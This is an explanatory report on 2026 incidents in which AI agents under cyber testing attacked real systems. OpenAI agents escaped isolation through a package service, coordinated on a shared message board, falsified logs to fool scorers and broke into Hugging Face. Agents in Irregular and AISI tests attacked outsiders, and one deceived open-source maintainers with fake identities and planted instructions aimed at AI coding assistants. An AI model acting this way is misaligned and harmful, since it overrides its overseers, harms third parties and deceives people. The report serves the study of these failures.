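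The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. In this respect the live network resembled AISI's earlier simulated range, The Last Ones, which had no active defenders. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview took over the simulated company in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither result shows whether an agent could get past people who were trying to stop it. A live test could measure this if most of the defenders did not know about it, as in the tests that DORA requires of banks, but the people supervising the agent would then have to prevent harm without the defenders' help.

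Published results are probably also more favourable than the full record. Companies that sell AI testing have a reason to publicise a top ranking or a famous target and to leave out weeks in which the agent found nothing. Owners may be reluctant to publish a test that interrupted their service. Lin and colleagues did report the agents that found nothing, but OpenAI supported their work with an unrestricted gift, and the university took part knowing that researchers would be watching closely.

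*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) points out that live systems also change. If an agent does better in December than in June, the reason may be a better model or a new flaw in the network. The paper suggests keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding new ones based on recently disclosed flaws. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies of their test environment that other researchers can run. These would make the results easier to repeat but would not reflect later changes to the live network.

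## Agents that broke out of a test: OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face had not agreed to this, unlike the university that hosted ARTEMIS. This is the clearest known case of agents defeating the isolation around a test, because they got past controls that OpenAI had built to keep them off the internet. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a security incident.

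### A closed test with one permitted connection

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and a research model it never intended to release. It had trained the research model to work persistently and to cooperate with other agents. Both models ran without cyber classifiers. Each agent was instructed to use only its assigned flaw.

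The agents ran in separate containers with no direct internet connection. They still had to install software, so OpenAI let them download packages from its own copy of JFrog's Artifactory. This service ran inside OpenAI's research network and fetched packages from public registries.

This arrangement gave the agents an indirect path to the internet through the service. It also linked agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, because many of them shared a login to the service. The agents stayed isolated only as long as the service did nothing but deliver packages.

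### From notes in May to the internet in July

The trouble began during training, before the ExploitGym runs. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried and failed to get them through a request-forgery flaw, which lets someone make a server send requests on their behalf. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. Their shared login already let them write to the service, so they did not have to break anything to do this.

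By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a request-forgery flaw in the package service, partly with the help of information on the board. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a different, previously unknown flaw in how the service checked logins and made themselves administrators. Over the next week they ran their own commands on the service and exchanged passwords there.

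The agents generated so much activity that the service went offline late on 4 July. OpenAI's staff then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared login and blocked the routes they knew about. They reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and the cyber evaluations resumed the next day.

The repair held for less than two days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents again reached the internet through the service and opened an open-source project's public bug tracker. Later that day they set up a new message board by a different method. OpenAI had erased the old notes, but the research model had trained during the weeks when the first board was in use. On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machine running their containers. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from going further until that agent bypassed the controls through the package service.

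### What the agents reached

The agents broke into another organisation's system before they entered Hugging Face's servers. On 9 July they took control of an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login. The application was for running CyberGym, the benchmark of real software flaws, and the agents used it as a relay to the internet. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised. Also on 9 July, agents found an exposed password for a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They kept tools and stolen passwords in that account until 13 July.

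On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens, which work like passwords, in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for the other agents. Early on 11 July an agent exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face's servers handle uploaded datasets, exposing some of a server's passwords. That afternoon agents ran commands on the servers through a code-injection flaw, which lets an attacker pass off commands as data. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one server process to having administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

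OpenAI gives the extent of the intrusion as follows:

- The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers, the processes that prepare datasets for the live site, and took full control of at least one machine underneath.
- They gained administrator-level access to one cluster, which OpenAI also describes as read-only, and started a program with high privileges in another.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
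- They took passwords and keys for databases, the private company network, the staff messaging platform and dozens of outside services.
- They copied private data, including a 731 MB file from a user's account, and placed some of what they took in public repositories.

Agents also altered a private code repository on 13 July and proposed the change for review. The proposal was closed without being merged, so the change never reached the live site.

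In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some acted as coordinators and assigned others to particular parts of it.

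About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 agents also contributed to the intrusion. One ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and others read private data. These agents had fewer safeguards than the version customers use.

The attack weakened after about 1.30 a.m. on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. If so, luck may have limited the damage. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

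On 19 July, agents made a further attack on OpenAI's own network, taking administrator control of a cluster and reading 956 stored passwords and keys. In a separate run, agents based on another internal model regained control of the package service with keys that the earlier agents had left behind. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs.

### How the accounts compare

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the files in the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own incident. It had also found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package service. The match between the two companies' separate findings is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and it does not depend on OpenAI's word alone.

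OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July but gave few details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the company promised a technical report without giving a date. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences.

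OpenAI and the outside researchers each published a report on 26 August. The reports agree on the order of events, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI drew on the researchers' findings, and the researchers took some technical details of the attack from timelines by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

OpenAI says an agent found 14 Hugging Face tokens on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. OpenAI believes the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk's team thinks most were trying to learn how the scoring worked.

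A more serious difference is over whether agents managed to falsify the logs of their own actions, which some tried to do to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had falsified some entries. The two teams may mean different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy. The falsified entries the researchers found were small and obvious tests, so they hardly weaken the main account, though more skilful changes would have been harder to find.

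### What the reviewers could not see

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the researchers did not examine the message board from May or the attack on OpenAI's network on 19 July. The agreed questions also did not cover how badly the agents had compromised each system, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether the agents had attacked targets unrelated to Hugging Face. The figures of 41 workers and four repositories therefore come mainly from OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI (2026) says it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm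 CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models did.

The researchers' evidence became much better over time. OpenAI first gave them about 285 selected transcripts, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. It later supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, and the agents in that set had written well over 95% of the messages on the main board. But only one transcript came from before 6 July, and the researchers had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the preceding days. They could not query the research model, which OpenAI had restricted access to, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the machines that ran the package service, so the researchers could not rule out that agents had changed the board.

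OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. It cut details of how it had trained and used the research model, how large the agents' working budgets were, and how often their containers restarted. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers say that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

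Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though it was one of the two models under investigation. They found that it made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was assessing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The figure of 700 attackers comes from this automated analysis and is best treated as an estimate.

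### Where the agents left their scope

The dates of the Hugging Face attack give a misleading idea of when the agents first exceeded their permission. Judged by the conditions of authorisation, the main steps look like this:

| Date | Step | Owner of the system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Downloading packages from the package service | OpenAI | Within scope |
| 8 May | Trying to reach the internet through the service | OpenAI | First clear breach of scope, though the attempt failed |
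| From 12 May | Leaving notes in the service | OpenAI | Breach: permitted system, unapproved use |
| 13 May | Using a stranger's exposed Hugging Face token | The user and Hugging Face | First known intrusion on an outsider |
| 26 June | Taking administrator control of the service | OpenAI | Intrusion into the developer's own system |
| 8 July | Reading a public bug-tracking page | An open-source project | Breach of the test's scope, but no intrusion on the project |
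| 9 July | Taking over the application hosted on Modal | Modal's customer | First break-in at an outsider's system in the July attack |
| 11 to 13 July | Entering the production systems | Hugging Face | Intrusion |

An agent had written a file to the package service on 20 April, but OpenAI does not explain why. The attempt on 8 May is a clearer starting point because the agent was trying to get around a restriction on its access. The notes that followed are a milder breach. OpenAI had given the agents a login for the service so that they could fetch software, but permission to use a system for one purpose does not cover everything the login allows.

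OpenAI owned the package service that the agents took over on 26 June, but the takeover was still an intrusion because OpenAI had not authorised an attack on the service. The agents attacked OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, not JFrog's own systems, but JFrog still had to repair the flaws because other customers might be running the same software.

The agent did not need to escape to carry out the intrusion of 13 May, because OpenAI had given that training run access to the internet. It used a token that somebody had accidentally made public. It had no permission to use the token, as with the employee's password in the Ostrel example. OpenAI does not say whether the token opened anything private. Under a stricter definition, the first intrusion would be on 26 May, when agents used strangers' tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a relay there. OpenAI has found no evidence linking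 that activity to the July attack. Under either definition, the agents had misused outsiders' accounts weeks before they broke into anyone's servers.

The owner of the application hosted on Modal had not consented to anyone taking control of it either, even though it required no login. Reading the bug-tracking page was different, because the project had published it for anyone to read. The agents broke OpenAI's rules by going online, but reading the page did not wrong the project.

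None of the conditions was met at Hugging Face. Even if all 14 users had willingly lent the agents their tokens, they could have consented only to the use of their own accounts, not to an attack on the company's servers. Hugging Face had not agreed to a test, so it had not set which systems, methods or hours were permitted, and it had no contact at OpenAI whom it could ask to stop. It could only cut off access. When it did so on 13 July, at least one agent mistook the lockout for a technical fault and decided to wait for the service to recover.

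## Tests left open to the internet by mistake or by design

OpenAI's agents had to defeat several controls before they could reach Hugging Face. In other tests in 2026, agents attacked outsiders without having to break out, because their test environments were already connected to the internet. Sometimes the connection was a mistake that nobody had noticed, but AISI allowed it deliberately.

The known accidental cases all come from environments built by Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests AI models for their developers. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each said that at least one of its models attacked a real organisation from inside an Irregular test.

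### Anthropic's four incidents

In July Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs, after using AI agents to search the records of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. The search missed a set of records that turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic (2026) raised the total to four incidents in seven runs.

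Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search makes a large number of undiscovered cases unlikely, though it again relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

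Each of the four tests was a capture-the-flag exercise in which one agent worked alone, without cyber classifiers, for 10 to 34 hours. The prompt incorrectly described the agent as having no internet access and did not specify which systems the agent was allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent attacked the simulated application for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then looked for anything else the company might own and found a real business with a nearly identical name, whose web application was online. It downloaded every user's email address, read the users' data and chat histories, and deleted a user's account. It stopped only when the application no longer responded.

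Three more runs of the same test attacked the same business. In all four runs, the agent recognised at some point that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic's July account of this incident mentioned stolen passwords and access to several hundred rows of live data, but not the deletion. The deletion matters because a deleted record, unlike a stolen password, may be impossible to replace.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a certain Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name so that the company's simulated machines would install it.

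The agent needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it treated a phone number as a requirement for getting one. It spent hundreds of actions looking for a number. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to buy a number. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted, opened the account and published three versions of the package. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside machines had installed it.

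Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. In July it had described only one of them this way, so a reader could have assumed the other 14 were ordinary users. The correction makes the incident less alarming, but one company's scanner still leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database. The agent was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out of time.

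As in the example of the package registry and Ostrel Parcels, publishing the package was an intrusion whatever company the agent had in mind.

The third incident began when the test environment shut down its own target. Irregular's environment allowed the target machine to run for only 24 hours, and the agent, an unreleased research model, was still working on it when the time expired. The agent went looking for the missing machine and scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet. It took machines at neighbouring addresses for the targets of other contestants and tried to enter several of them. It got into one, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. (Anthropic at first wrote that it had entered several, and corrected this on 10 September.)

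This agent eventually saw the name of a real company, judged the company out of scope and stopped. In July Anthropic cited the stop as a reason for cautious optimism about its newest models. Anthropic has since replayed the run many times and now thinks the stop may have been luck.

The fourth incident, in January, was the earliest. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. Because the task was now impossible, the agent tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to end the run seven more times. Between these attempts, it found the same route to the internet that the research model would later use, reached a stranger's machine, and gained administrator access with a password stored in a file there. It collected more passwords, changed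 settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent reached its limit on tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

Anthropic finds this incident the least worrying of the four, largely because the model tried to quit. The machine's owner has less reason to be reassured, because an agent that cannot end an impossible task will keep trying things, and this one could reach other people's computers.

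In three of the four incidents, the agent turned to the internet after its assigned task had stalled: one agent could not find the flag, one had lost its target when a timer ran out, and one had broken its target by accident. The Mythos 5 case may be different, because the exercise's designers may have intended the agent to publish the package. Anthropic thinks this is plausible but does not know. If they did, the exercise needed an imitation of PyPI inside the range, because closing the connection alone would have made the intended solution impossible.

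None of the break-ins that Anthropic described in July required much skill. The agents used weak passwords, pages that required no login, and well-known kinds of flaw. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a model not behaving as its developer intends), partly because the methods were simple and partly because the prompt had given the models false information about their internet access. It withdrew that reading in September, and now says that the models discounted evidence that they were online and pursued the task recklessly, even where doing so could cause harm.

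The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A better-behaved model might have stopped at the first real system, but it would have been compensating for the testers' mistake.

### Similar cases at OpenAI and Meta

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident of the same kind. Irregular had told the company on 29 July that OpenAI models had reached the internet from an exercise that was supposed to be isolated. The fictional target's name matched the address of a real website, which a model attacked. As at Anthropic, the instructions said there was no internet access. The model appears to have exploited a basic flaw, and it found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had identified no effects beyond the site's own data, but it had not finished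 its audit. OpenAI did not name the model or say how many runs were involved.

A day later, a Meta spokesperson told reporters that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a security flaw in another company, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).

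Other details of the Meta incident are less certain. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the other company's internal systems. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm involving AI, recorded that Meta had not publicly confirmed the version or a fuller account of what happened inside the company. A letter to Meta from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) nevertheless treated the version number as something Meta had disclosed. The reported changes matter more than the model's name, because altering a live system is more serious than reading from it.

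Google's position is the least documented. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer. The listing alone does not show that a Google model attacked a real system.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August, after its customers had made their disclosures. It concentrates on one scenario, in which the agent plays a malicious employee of a medium-sized company and tries to get sensitive data out of the company's production database. The engineers invented the company's name. Irregular normally checks that such a name does not belong to a real business or website, but the check missed a little-known domain.

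The prompt gave the agent the company's name and the internal network addresses of the simulated target. In most runs the agent kept to those addresses, but in a handful it targeted the real domain, usually late in the exercise and after hundreds of steps. Agents exploited flaws there, extracted credentials and gained access to a production database. One agent went to another website with a somewhat similar name, where it found credentials that somebody had posted publicly.

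Anthropic stated that the prompts set no limits on where to look, so an agent could know where its target was without knowing that everything else was forbidden. According to Irregular, the addresses were enough for most agents most of the time, but an agent that had failed at those addresses could still search for the company's name.

Irregular says that all the later disclosures concern the issue that Anthropic first reported on 30 July and are not materially separate incidents. It also says that the issue arose from a single scenario. A single scenario may well explain the attacks by Opus 4.7, OpenAI's models and Meta's model, but it cannot explain everything that happened in Irregular's environments. Anthropic's first three incidents each used a different scenario, and the January incident, which became public after Irregular's post, took place in another challenge. In all of these incidents,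 the test environment had an open internet connection.

Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's July figures are consistent with that, at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But Irregular says that testing a model before release involves at least thousands of simulations. If the rate is just under one in 10,000, an agent could attack an outsider once every few rounds of testing. Irregular did not publish the total number of simulations, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many incidents there were.

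The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts criticised the post for leaving such questions open. Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been in total, and had earlier declined to say whether there were any beyond those the three developers had announced.

The cause of the open connection is also unclear. Anthropic describes both a misconfiguration that neither company knew about and a misunderstanding between them. A misconfiguration means that someone set up the network wrongly, whereas a misunderstanding could mean that Irregular thought some internet access was acceptable while Anthropic was telling its models they had none. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but also argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test and promises to agree each exercise's set-up more clearly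 with its customers. Both failures may have contributed.

Time pressure could have made either more likely. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which leaves little time to run thousands of simulations and also check every name and network path. Irregular does not blame the deadline for the incidents.

It is also not known how many real organisations were attacked because of the shared name. Irregular says that models from more than one customer targeted the domain. Opus 4.7 found users in the business's database with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created them. Several agents, perhaps from competing developers, therefore probably attacked the same small website. But the other runs of Opus 4.7 could have created some of those users, and none of the companies has named the site. Globes reports that OpenAI and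 Anthropic continued to work with Irregular after the incidents.

### AISI's deliberately open test

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access, a distinction that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also draws. The agents ran on virtual machines separate from the institute's other systems, and none of them tried to attack those systems.

The test took place between 25 and 28 July and compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. According to OpenAI, the agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. In 10 of the attempts, AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that it had not intended to permit. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

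Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%). The other five models had no recorded cases in a combined 44 runs. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing platform GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents had similarly made contact through notes in a package service before the Hugging Face attack.

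The most serious sequence began with mistaken identity, as the attacks at Irregular had. An agent running on Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to its fictional scenario. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces, it found a real open-source project and apparently took it to be part of the exercise. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the project as myNetwork.

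The agent wrote a change to the project's code, hid malware in it and presented it as a fix for a crash. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they trust. Open-source projects accept changes from strangers, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to approve them. The agent researched the project's maintainers and tried to deceive them into approving its change.

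It emailed both maintainers under invented identities and sent files through an online file-transfer service. Some of the messages contained malicious code. It also planted instructions in a bug report, intended for an AI coding assistant to read and obey. It left a fake automated message for any later AI agent, stating that the change had already been approved.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, became suspicious and tried the code in an isolated environment, which the agent was briefly able to access. Demir then warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It used a second account to vouch for the code, planning to post the comment a few minutes after its denial so that the two would seem unconnected. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".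 The agent also considered starting again under a new identity.

The maintainer refused the change, so the malware never reached the project's users. The effort lasted about a day and a half. AISI says that in several of the 19 cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful, and that no technical barrier in those cases would reliably stop a more capable agent.

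The two incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol were milder. In the first, it used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had exposed publicly while it was looking for a way into the range. It also tried to get around GitHub's request limits and opened accounts with outside network services. In the second, it exposed a server in its test environment to the public internet. The server held code meant to exploit a flaw in the simulated network. It did not work as intended, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

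AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, although it says some had a limited effect in contained circumstances. The maintainers and Demir still spent time dealing with an attacker they had no reason to expect. AISI had never before seen an agent deceive a real person this seriously without being prompted to, according to a passage from the technical report in Socket's *UK Cyber Test*.

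### Why the open test went wrong

AISI names persistence as the first of several causes. The agent kept looking for ways to reach a hard goal, including ways its operators had not considered. One of the methods it tried was deception, which nobody had told it to use.

AISI made this worse by configuring the prompt wrongly in a number of runs, so that the task appeared to the agent to be solvable only by going outside the intended scope. This resembles the stalled exercises at Anthropic. The error does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI now plans extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

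The open internet connection was another cause. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its other evaluations already used fine-grained controls on what agents could reach, and Willison was surprised that this one did not. He wrote that, with the connection open and the cyber classifiers off, it was "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets.

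That argument is persuasive about the risk in general, but it goes too far if it means that anyone could have predicted what happened. Five of the seven models had the same connection and did nothing that AISI recorded as unsanctioned. The connection was also meant for downloading tools, which is very different from sending emails under false names.

AISI's last explanation concerns its instructions to the agents. OpenAI says the prompt listed the simulated networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but did not specify what the agents could and could not do on the internet. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

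Anthropic said in July that Claude would probably never have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt did name the systems in scope, and two models went beyond them anyway. The comparison is not exact, because AISI's agents also knew that they were allowed to use the internet. Still, it suggests that a list of permitted targets is not enough when an agent also has permission to use the internet without stated limits. The agent may treat anything it can do online as a way of reaching the listed target. Human penetration testers would normally find the missing limits in their rules of engagement, such as a ban on deceiving anyone outside the client's company.

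The two kinds of case need different remedies. At Irregular, the people responsible for the tests did not know that the agents had internet access, so they never weighed the danger. Checking the network before each run could have revealed the connection. AISI already knew its agents had internet access, and had weighed the risk but misjudged it. It now intends to grant access only when the people running a test can justify it.

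### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases by what the organisers intended and what they told the agents. The "written scope" entries show whether the prompt identified the systems an agent was allowed to attack. The entries for OpenAI and Meta are less certain than the others because both companies published fewer details.

| Case | Internet access intended? | Written scope? | What the agent was told about the internet | Who was affected |
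|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | No | No limits; Irregular says the prompt gave the target's internal addresses | It had no access | A business with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and its users |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | No | No | It had no access | PyPI; security companies that ran the package on 15 machines, one of which also had its database entered |
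| Anthropic: research model | No | No | It had no access | One company whose system it entered; the owners of others it tried to enter |
| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 | No | No | It had no access | The owner of one machine; a person whose private information it read |
| OpenAI: unnamed model at Irregular | No | Irregular says the prompt gave the target's internal addresses | It had no access | A website whose address matched the fictional target's name |
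| Meta: Muse Spark at Irregular | No | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | An unnamed company |
| AISI: Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes, with some named exclusions | It had access, with no rules on how to use it | The maintainers of myNetwork, the student who tested the code, and GitHub |
| AISI: GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes, with some named exclusions | It had access, with no rules on how to use it | GitHub and outside network services |

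## What the agents knew about their targets

Anthropic wrongly told its agents in their prompts that they had no internet access, so the agents may have attacked real companies while believing that everything they could reach was part of an exercise. Whether an agent believed its target was real is a separate question from whether it believed the target was in scope, and from whether either belief changed what it did.

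An agent may recognise a real company and assume that the company has agreed to take part, as the university in the ARTEMIS study had. It may also attack a system that it knows is out of scope, as Wijk and colleagues found at Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

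### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

The models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. In July, Anthropic relied on this text to infer what Claude believed. Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation, so the company concluded that Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

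A model does not always write down everything that influences its next action, and it may write a justification for something it was going to do anyway. Questioning it afterwards is also unreliable, because the answers depend on the wording. Models often answered a general question such as "What's going on?" differently from a direct question about the internet.

Anthropic therefore combined several methods to study the three incidents it had disclosed in July. It stopped the record of a run at chosen points and asked the model about its situation. It also used resampling, which meant editing the evidence in front of the model, restarting the model from such points, and counting how often the model still took the harmful action. It used interpretability tools to look for concepts in the model's internal activity that may not appear in its text.

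Resampling is the most useful of these for the third question, because it shows whether different evidence leads to different actions. It is still imperfect, because a Claude model had to imitate the replies of the computers under attack, and the restarted model started from a record in which it might already have behaved badly. AI graders also classified most of the results, so comparisons between edited and unedited runs are more reliable than any single percentage.

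### Mythos 5 kept going

Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, had plenty of evidence that it was online. Anthropic showed each reply the agent had received from a computer, without the rest of the record, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the agent had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It described what it saw as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question of whether the system was real in the rest.

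Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so while pursuing its task. At one point it noticed that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups looked real. It reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then decided it was probably in a simulation.

When questioned soon after it settled on the plan, the agent acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to around 15% by about action 250 and was close to zero when the agent published the package, at about action 1,400. It jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the record of the agent's earlier work for the second time. The evidence about the internet had not changed at that moment, so the agent's stated belief must have depended partly on how the record presented the past.

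Other answers were inconsistent too. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic said that its operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had said it would not take the next step against a real target and estimated a 5% chance that the target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2%.

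The researchers then added more signs of a live system, such as genuine security certificates, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of runs in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, much the same as before.

Only an unambiguous statement stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. It never did so when Anthropic inserted a line saying that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of runs. These results suggest that the model was reckless even if it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, because it went ahead while acknowledging that it might be wrong.

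The interpretability results hint that Mythos 5 did not entirely believe its surroundings were simulated. It called them simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of those, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description produced text suggesting that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no such doubt. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool sometimes invents things. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

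### Opus 4.7 assumed that it had permission

When Anthropic questioned Claude Opus 4.7 at various points in the attack, 89% of its answers identified the target as a real company, and the rest expressed uncertainty. In 75% of answers, it also stated that it was authorised to access the system. On average, it assigned a 47% probability to a real company having made an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% to the correct explanation, that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

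The agent inferred that it had permission because it could reach the website from the exercise and the company's name matched the fictional target's. Neither fact shows that the owner consented. In reruns of key moments, the model's reasoning raised the question of ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time. But when the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it had no permission. It could evidently recognise what authorisation requires, but did not check for it until asked.

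The edits to its record had a clearer effect than those for Mythos 5:

| Evidence added to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| A notice from the site that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it reading only |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

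Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more proof of this made no difference, but it did respond to evidence about permission. Its error is therefore easier to correct than Mythos 5's, although an owner who had never heard of the test would have no particular reason to put up a notice about permission.

### The research model's fortunate stop

The internal research model was the only one of the three that investigated whether its surroundings were real. After its target disappeared, it used about 50,000 tokens on the question, ran several tests and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. Some of the evidence was confusing, such as a well-known public file store that seemed to be missing and replies that arrived implausibly fast, but most of it pointed to the real internet. A separate copy of the model classed 66% of the evidence as real, compared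 with 31% in the original run. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

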